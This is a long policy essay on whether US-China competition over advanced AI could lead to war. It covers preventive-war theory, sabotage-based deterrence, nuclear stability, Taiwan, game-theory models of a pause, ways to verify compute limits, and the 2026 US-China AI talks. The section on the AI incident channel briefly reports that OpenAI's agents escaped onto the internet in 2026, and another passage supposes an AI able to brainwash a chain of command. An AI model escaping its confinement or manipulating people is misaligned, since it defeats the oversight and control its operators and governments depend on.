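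A lab in first place has little more influence over norms than one in second, so OpenAI or Anthropic could slow down by a few weeks without losing much influence. A lab would lose more if it fell out of the leading group. For the United States, the lead that matters most is in chips, and slower research would not reduce it.

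## Could the rivalry lead to war over technology?

America's lead in chips gives it influence over countries that want to buy them, but it may also frighten China, which can't buy the best ones. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, and its rival, unsure what they are for, responds with steps of its own. Both can end up less safe than before, although neither meant to attack.

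A security dilemma explains an arms race better than it explains a war. For a war to start, at least one government has to decide that fighting is better than carrying on as before. If it attacks because it expects to be weaker later, the attack is called preventive. A pre-emptive attack aims to hit an enemy who is about to strike.

### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

War is expensive, so two rivals who agree on how it would probably end should be able to settle on a similar division without fighting. Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains that they sometimes can't, because a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

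Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning today but only a 0.2 chance next year, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting today is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state. Next year the rising state could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it won't settle for less than that. If the declining state waits, it can get at most 0.3, so it attacks now.

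Both states would have done better with a permanent equal split, worth 0.5 to each. The rising state would promise one today, but nothing would stop it from demanding more next year.

The result changes as war becomes more expensive:

| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | What the declining state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Attacks |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | Depends on the bargain it expects |
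| 0.5, as with nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 to 0.7 | Waits |

In this example, the declining state is certain to attack only if its chance of winning will fall by more than twice each side's losses from war.

The rising state could try to avoid war by making concessions today. In Fearon's model, it can give up everything in dispute for the first period, but even that may not be enough. Suppose the dispute comes up every year and each year counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. The first year is then worth a tenth of the total. If the rising state takes all it can afterwards, the declining state gets 0.1 for the first year and 0.09 for all later years. That total of 0.19 is less than half the 0.4 it expects from fighting.

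Neither side in this scenario has misjudged the other's strength or motives. The declining state, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect an attack. The problem is harder to solve than a security dilemma because better information about the rival won't remove it.

America is usually described as the rising state, since its models are ahead and recursive self-improvement may widen the gap. Washington could promise never to use superintelligence to coerce China, but the promise wouldn't bind a later president who had it. For now, nuclear weapons put the two countries in the bottom row of the table. But a cyberattack on a data centre might do the attacker very little harm, so by the same reasoning, secret sabotage is much more likely than open war.

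States also go to war because they hide their strength. In 1904 Japan's army was much better than Russian leaders believed. Japan couldn't prove this without revealing how it planned to win, and Russia refused to compromise partly because it thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. AI could lead to similar mistakes, since a government that demonstrated a new cyberweapon to impress its rival would also help the rival defend against it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both causes of war, hidden strength and especially broken promises, apply to superintelligence, and it sees a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

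### When leaders might attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the danger in their analysis depends on four things:

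- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well the different kinds of preventive attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands from it once it is stronger.

The risk of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as electricity did in Ding's account, because the other side then has time to adapt.

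Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The most likely attacker would then be the leading country, which at present would probably be America. The worked example suggests that this is because a country with the only AGI has a great deal to lose when a rival catches up, and the AGI may have reduced the losses the country would expect from attacking. The leader also knows that the technology works, whereas a country that is behind would be going to war based on a forecast. The main evidence against this is America's restraint during its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb.

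Some Americans are already considering an attack on a rival that gets close to AGI first. At least one analyst has argued that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the United States should consider striking the data centres behind it, perhaps before the AI system was finished.

China may have less reason to attack than the theory implies. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND points out that Beijing might be happy to let America get to AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and use it better. It would then want American labs intact so that it could spy on them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

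Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or America going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they recall that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take a similar risk if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with a cyberattack that spoils a training run and escalate to a missile attack on a data centre. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. In Fearon's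 terms, the threat is meant to prevent the shift in power that would make war attractive.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A government can tell when missiles have hit it, but it would have to judge when a rival's AI work had become a bid for dominance. That is hard when the same data centres serve banks and train new models, and recursive self-improvement could leave only months to decide. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes that he thinks MAIM needs to meet the conditions for deterrence. It would need a line that both governments could recognize before either crossed it.

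Sabotage might also fail. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to America and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. A lab that lost a data centre might still have copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they built it. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would work.

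A more violent attack would be more effective but harder to threaten credibly. In an April 2025 essay responding to MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons weren't credible because they risked so great a catastrophe. A threat to risk the same catastrophe over a training run would be even harder to believe.

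If both sides carry out their threats, the exchange favours whoever is behind. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, compare it to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. If America has nine units of compute and China has one, and each destroys all of the other's, China loses one unit and America loses nine. America therefore can't deter sabotage just by threatening to do the same, and threatening something worse could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

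Defenders of MAIM can reply that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage whether or not anyone approves, so it is better for governments to agree on what would provoke an attack. They can add that sabotage doesn't have to work every time, because a state planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on a model might hesitate if it expected a rival to ruin the project one time in three. But repeated sabotage that works some of the time amounts to a permanent covert conflict, and each new attack could escalate it.

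*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a game-theory model to find that mutual sabotage can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by stopping on its own. That doesn't make sabotage safe, and in the model the possibility of pre-emptive strikes adds instability. Cooperation becomes possible when the model also includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

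Mueller describes other ways to discourage an attack. A country can protect its data centres and spread them out, threaten to punish an attacker, or offer rewards for restraint. Protection is expensive and slows AI work, and an attacker can still choose whichever weak point remains. Punishment requires knowing who attacked. RAND ran its exercise *Robot Insurgency* four times with different participants. Players acting as senior American officials had to respond to a huge cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. China might well deny sabotaging a lab, and a president would have to decide whether to retaliate on uncertain evidence.

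In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for putting resilience first, whether or not America wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to MAIM in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint and assurance along with resilience, in place of threats of preventive war. A country can build resilience alone and without threatening anyone. But if it worked perfectly, it would also remove a rival's last means of stopping a bid for dominance, and the rival might attack before the other country's defenses were complete.

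### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

China and America stay in the bottom row of the table only as long as each can retaliate after being attacked. In a 2025 chapter in the same volume as Mueller's, Fearon explains why he doubts that even a superintelligence could end that ability.

To disarm a rival, a surprise attack has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost at once. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would still have a 63 percent chance of missing at least one. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation, so nobody could trust an AI's estimate of success. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys and by moving its weapons at random, since no AI can predict a random choice it can't observe. If AI could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, a country could put its missile submarines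 in a large lake where enemy ships can't follow.

The 63 percent figure depends on the failures being independent. A more worrying case is a cyberattack on the command system, which might disable every weapon at once. Fearon thinks the damage would probably be temporary and that states can defend against such an attack by keeping command systems off outside networks and using codes on paper. He also doubts that a missile shield could be reliable against manoeuvring weapons and large numbers of decoys. Even if a shield were reliable, a country could smuggle warheads in or send them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

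Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth matters against nuclear weapons. The country has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no other state can safely invade it. He concludes that an AI-driven economic boom wouldn't give America the power to conquer or easily coerce a nuclear rival.

This argument is strong if the AI has to work through sensors, missiles and factories. It applies much less to powers nobody has imagined, which Fearon deliberately sets aside. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in the chain of command, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not be the worst problem by then.

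Wars depend on what leaders believe, however, and leaders may not share Fearon's view. Mueller stresses that the fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is impossible. Fearon himself expects some danger from countermeasures, since a government that fears for its weapons may build more of them, hide them abroad or prepare to launch them sooner. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

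### Would faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, argues that the danger lies in the long period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. Similar uncertainty caused repeated crises between America and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. She argues that relations could be steadier if countries got through this period quickly and were open enough for rivals to follow each other's progress. Later, AGI could help governments simulate a crisis and see how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

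Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause wars, as it did in 1904. But in Fearon's model, preventive war happens when both sides can see exactly what is coming. If China could follow America's progress clearly and saw that it would be helpless in a year, openness would only help it decide when to act. Faster development makes this worse by leaving less time for China to adapt or for the two governments to reach a settlement. Her argument is therefore strongest if AGI does not give a decisive advantage, because openness would then calm needless fears.

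She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that labs would publish enough for outsiders to judge it. AI has since moved much faster, as she wanted, but labs have been less open than she wanted and still keep their strongest models to themselves.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite in the same volume. He thinks a fast race leaves too little time to agree on safety standards, and that a country that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first.

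### Taiwan and the chip controls

A war between America and China could start over something other than AGI, most likely Taiwan. Beijing claims the island, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

China would gain little by seizing the factories, because they depend on Dutch machines, foreign materials and a skilled workforce, and would probably stop working soon after an invasion. But it could gain something by denying them to America. Export controls already keep most of TSMC's best AI chips out of China, so a blockade would cut off much more of America's new supply than of China's. The controls therefore reduce what China would lose by stopping production, although Trump's decision to allow H200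 sales to China slightly offsets this.

If China went to war over Taiwan, American companies would keep the chips they already had, so China would still be far behind in compute for some years. It would also lose much of its foreign trade and might have to fight the American navy. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, so the race is more likely to affect when a war starts than to be the whole reason for it.

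AI could change the fighting too. Fearon expects it to improve the targeting of ordinary missiles, which might help China disable American bases early in a war. He thinks AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground or water, where they are exposed. Data centres would be targets whatever started the war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with America.

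Chinese leaders might also come to see the chip controls as economic warfare. The precedent is from July 1941, when the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. Japan bought most of its oil from America and had stored at most about two years' supply. Its leaders decided to fight while they still could, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was. Japan's navy would have stopped moving without oil, while China still has a growing economy and its own chip industry without Nvidia's best chips. So far it has responded by spending heavily on that industry and restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many factories need. The comparison with Japan would fit better if Chinese leaders decided that compute was as vital as oil and that their own chips would never catch up.

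### Faster decisions in a crisis

Military AI could make an existing crisis more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons respond to each other faster than commanders can intervene. Officers might also follow an AI's recommendation without knowing how the AI reached it. Rendall and colleagues add that a country that feared for its deterrent might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to order retaliation if its leaders were killed.

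They also worry about undetected cyberattacks. If each side had secretly broken into the other's command systems, both might expect to win. Fearon sees a possible benefit, because commanders who suspect an enemy is inside their systems may hesitate to start anything complicated.

There is less evidence that machines would start a war by themselves. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't begin by accident, since leaders still have to choose to fight. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also predicts that AI won't start a nuclear war "anytime soon". But faster weapons could give leaders less time to choose, which is one reason the US and Chinese governments' 2026 agreement on military crisis communications matters.

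### What past arms races show

Political scientists have tried for decades to find out whether arms races cause wars. In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Much of Wallace's result came from how he measured arms races and counted wars. He treated the pairs of countries in each world war as separate cases, so a few very large wars counted many times. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different measures. He found that only about a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up ended in war, and that ten of the thirteen wars he counted had no such build-up before them. Susan Sample later found that build-ups did make disputes more likely to escalate, but that the link was much weaker once countries had nuclear weapons.

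Countries that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight, so even a strong link between arms races and wars wouldn't prove that one causes the other. Before 1914, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, but by 1912 Britain had largely won and the rivalry had cooled. German generals were more worried about Russia, which was due to finish enlarging its army by about 1917, and some of them wanted to fight before then. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. America and the Soviet Union, by contrast, spent four decades in an arms race without fighting each other directly, and for most of that time neither expected the other to gain a decisive advantage soon.

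An attack on an AI project would more closely resemble past attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and America struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries had a nuclear weapon. In 1969, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's small arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack. This record suggests that governments will attack to stop a dangerous technology when the target can't do terrible damage in return, which makes an open strike by either China or America on the other unlikely.

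### What players do in war games

War games let researchers watch people make such decisions, though only in imaginary crises. The best-known one about AI is Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a board game that lasts four or five hours, usually with four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Its facilitators have reported on 43 games over four years. They saw races destabilize the imaginary world and international agreements between players often prove fragile. Cybersecurity was often critical because a team could steal technology it had failed to develop.

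RAND's exercises have a narrower setting, in which players act as senior American officials and advise the president after a sudden development in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one about AGI, called *Two Moonshots*. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Recommendations also depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

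This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that belief in a decisive and lasting advantage raises the danger of war. A game can't show how often a real government would attack, because players don't risk losing a real city and the designers decide in advance how quickly AI improves and what it can do. The result about beliefs is more useful than a count of simulated wars would be, because players given the same facts still reached different conclusions.

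### What would change the estimate

The danger of war would rise if leaders in Beijing came to believe that America was about to gain a permanent advantage. Slogans about winning AI forever would encourage that belief, and so would proof that an American lab had fully automated its research while Chinese models fell years behind. A shrinking American lead would reassure China, but if America had the only AGI, Washington might be tempted to attack before China caught up. A lead of a few months that neither government considered decisive would be safer than either situation.

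Changes in nuclear forces also affect the risk of war. If China built more submarines and mobile launchers, it would have less reason to fear a first strike and so less reason to act early, though Americans would probably see an arms race. An American missile shield that seemed to work against China's whole arsenal would be much more dangerous, even if, as Fearon expects, China could find a way around it.

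Building more factories for advanced chips outside Taiwan would make a blockade less damaging to America, and so less useful to China as a way to slow American AI. It could also make America less willing to defend the island, which might make an attack more tempting to Beijing. Whether the risk of war rises or falls depends on which of these effects Chinese leaders notice first.

Sabotage will probably provide the first evidence of whether the rivalry could lead to war. If one government caught the other damaging a training run and the dispute ended with expelled diplomats, that would suggest that both could keep such attacks limited. An attack that killed people, or one that a government blamed on the wrong country, would be a much worse sign.

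The danger would fall most if the stronger side could bind itself, because that would directly address the problem in Fearon's model. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments. For example, two governments might inspect one country's AI and confirm that it would refuse an order to disable the other's nuclear forces. But nobody can yet verify that about an AI, and the country that owned it could always train another.

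## Can the rivals agree to slow down together?

A joint slowdown would require less of the two governments than a promise about how they will use superintelligence. Each would only have to show that its labs are not rushing to build stronger AI, rather than prove what its AI would do in a war. Whether they would want such a deal, and keep it, depends mainly on how dangerous they think the race is.

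### The same race at different levels of danger

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, coming second −5 and a catastrophe −100. If neither country races, both get 0. Any race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, whether one country runs or both do, and two racers are equally likely to win. A country can then expect:

- 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* if it races alone
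- 2.5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* if both race, because 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5
- −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* if only its rival races.

| Outcome for one country | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 8.9 | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Both race | 1.5 | −2.6 | −12.9 |
| Only the rival races | −6.0 | −9.8 | −19.3 |

At 1 percent, both countries expect to gain from a race, so neither has a reason to sign an agreement. Between about 2.4 and 9.1 percent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that neither raced, but each would do better by racing whatever the other did, so promises alone won't solve the problem.

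When the risk is above 9.1 percent, racing alone is worth less than 0. Even a country that was certain to finish first would rather hold back if its rival did too, so restraint can last as long as each trusts the other. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The higher the risk, the less trust is needed. At a 10 percent risk, a country should hold back only if it is at least 87 percent sure that its rival will. At 15 percent, it needs to be about 50 percent sure, and at 30 percent, only 19 percent sure.

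But mutual racing is also stable in all three columns. A country whose rival is already racing faces the risk of catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This would change if a second racer added enough to the risk. For example, if one country racing creates a 10 percent risk and the other joining would raise it above about 17 percent, the other does better to stay out.

The thresholds depend heavily on the value of −100 assigned to a catastrophe. For someone who rates a catastrophe at −1,000, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between about 0.25 percent and about 1 percent.

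The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so persuading only one of them isn't enough. Trump calls warnings about AI a hoax, so he presumably thinks the risk is low. If Xi privately believed the risk was 15 percent, he would gladly keep an agreement, but he would expect America to race, and his best response would be to race too.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues worked out a fuller version of this game in May 2026. Each of two states chooses once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that pauses is slower but perfectly safe, while a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*. When both make the same choice, the more capable state wins with probability

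1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is how much luck affects the result.

If the two states are equally capable, a mutual pause is stable when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / 0.3 − 1,

and a state should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1) / 0.3 − 1.

Here *B* is 0.15/σ, the boost a state gets by racing against a rival that has paused. These are the results for the three settings that Roussel and colleagues chart:

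| Two equally capable states | Pause together if *C* is at least | Pause alone if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

These thresholds are low. A leader who thinks that losing control of AI would be twice as bad as winning is good should accept a mutual pause in every row of the table. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put *C* far above 8.9.

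A gap in capability makes agreement harder. Suppose, in the first setting, that the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause. Once *C* reaches about 1.4, the leader should pause whatever the follower does. But the follower won't pause until *C* reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In this model, a longer lead makes the follower less willing to pause, whereas Anthropic expects a longer American lead to make Beijing more willing to bargain.

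The model's main weakness is that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, only safely, whereas in a real moratorium nobody would build it. Suppose instead that a state that has paused can't win, and that a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each, the same average value as before. A state that races alone is then certain to finish first, and the threshold for pausing together rises from 1.6 to about 2.3. Pausing alone is never worthwhile, however terrible the catastrophe, because the careful state no longer has any chance of finishing before the careless one. The model's most hopeful result, that a state might pause without waiting for its rival, therefore depends on the assumption that a paused state can still win.

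Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures only how unpredictable the winner is. They admit that real states can respond to each other over time, that more than two might race, and that the loser might later build its own superintelligence. The 15 percent figure is their own judgement, based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

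They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which raises *C* as decision-makers see it. Their evidence includes Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has revoked, and polls such as one in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. But public polls are weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at the assumptions.

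### What inspectors could check

Roussel and colleagues mention verification only in a footnote, but it could make an agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the 5 percent column above, a country that secretly breaks the deal gains 4.5 if nobody notices. If its rival finds out in time and starts racing too, both end up with −2.6. Once the chance of timely discovery is above about 63 percent, cheating leaves a country worse off on average than keeping the deal. Inspections can therefore miss some violations and still work, provided they catch the rest before the cheating country's lead is too large to overcome.

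Chips are the easiest thing to count. So few factories make the advanced ones that inspectors could compare factory records with the chips they find in data centres. Smuggling has already left gaps in this record, because nobody has a full list of the chips that entered China illegally. Beijing would also have to open Huawei's supply chain to inspectors, though it built that supply chain to prevent interference from Washington. Chips that report their own location would help, but China may treat them as spying devices. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in chips made for the Chinese market.

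Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of power, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Inspectors have to go inside or install monitoring devices there to learn what the chips are doing.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers were following rules on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a declared run. They could also repeat small pieces of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. If 1 percent of the entries in a data centre's log were false, inspectors who repeated 300 random entries would have about a 95 percent chance of finding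 at least one false entry.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to verify an AI agreement. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Because the methods overlap, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But engineers had yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment, and the paper covered only rules for work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

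Training has also become harder to tell apart from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task, and to an outside monitor this can look much like answering customers. This makes pacing harder to verify than a complete stop, which inspectors can confirm from a data centre's electricity use. To enforce Larsen and Dean's proposed rule that a lab may spend 15 percent of its compute on research, inspectors would have to sort the lab's jobs into research and other work, and the lab would have a strong incentive to label experiments as work for customers.

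Algorithms are harder still, because a better training method can fit in a short document or a researcher's head. Better methods also make old limits too loose. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips five months to train. Someone cheating with 10,000 hidden chips would need more than four years. But if new methods cut the required compute to a third each year, then two years later the same hidden chips could do it in under six months. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limits or police what scientists study and publish.

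A draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in November 2025, would set very low limits. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which 16 such chips would take roughly five years to complete. The low limits leave a wide margin for better algorithms that need less computing. But the treaty would also bring university laboratories and many small companies under inspection, so governments would probably accept it only if they already thought the danger was extreme.

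Arms control treaties have varied in how they check compliance. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living outside one of the other's missile factories. A small AI project would be hard to detect, like a biological weapons programme, because it could use ordinary-looking equipment in an ordinary-looking building. A frontier training run would be easier to monitor, like a missile factory, at least until better algorithms reduce the hardware it needs.

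### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have not publicly discussed anything like inspections. They reached their first AI agreement of 2026 during Xi's state visit in September. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. Their armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

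The White House announced the same dialogue and channel, but claimed that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list uses only "AI". Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who thought the new working-level contacts might make relations more durable.

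The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents may be a better model for the AI channel than the Cold War hotline some people compared it to. The agreement listed events that required an immediate warning, such as an unexplained incident that might detonate a weapon. The AI channel has no such public list, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 shows why it needs one. Washington might have thought it had to warn Beijing only if the agents had reached a Chinese computer, while Beijing might have expected a warning as soon as they got onto the internet.

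Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the September summit, described the plans in a speech on November 10. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, but warned against "illusions" about their differences. A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

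On November 16, as Trump left for Asia, his administration tightened the limits on chips. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips, because Washington sees a higher risk that those chips will end up serving China. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's compute while preparing talks with China.

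Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" come from an interview Trump gave to NBC that day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but also "we didn't get into the definition". At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's version says Trump called for cooperation on AI but describes no specific mechanism.

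Trump's statements can be reconciled, because a president can reject global regulation and still accept a few limits with one rival. The reports show that the two leaders share an interest in having guardrails, but they haven't discussed what "minimum" means and so haven't agreed on any.

Bessent claimed a more specific result on November 20. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own targets during a battle, but the second might not. Xinhua reports neither version. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even Bessent's narrower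 version would extend that promise to conventional war if Beijing confirms it.

None of this would slow AI development. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said China had ordered few H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply.

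Ding fears that export controls prevent cooperation, and the timing of the chip rule provides some evidence on this. Xi still held the meeting and asked for coordination on safety. But he made no commitment that would require China to give anything up, so the talks may have survived because so little was being asked. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the improvement in relations.

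### What the labs can agree among themselves

American labs could agree to slow down without China's consent, but their agreement might break American law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a joint promise to delay better products. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would make buildings less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The labs would be delaying a danger rather than a remedy, but they too would be competitors agreeing to slow down research.

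Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" before the September summit. The Department of Justice (DOJ) also enforces the antitrust laws, so it could sue the labs for agreeing on their own guardrails.

The labs have some legally safer options. Each can slow down by itself, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. They can share methods for testing models, which restricts competition much less than agreeing on release dates. They can also ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its approval wouldn't stop a customer or a smaller competitor from suing for triple damages. Congress could remove the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by setting the limits itself, since obeying a law doesn't count as conspiring with competitors.

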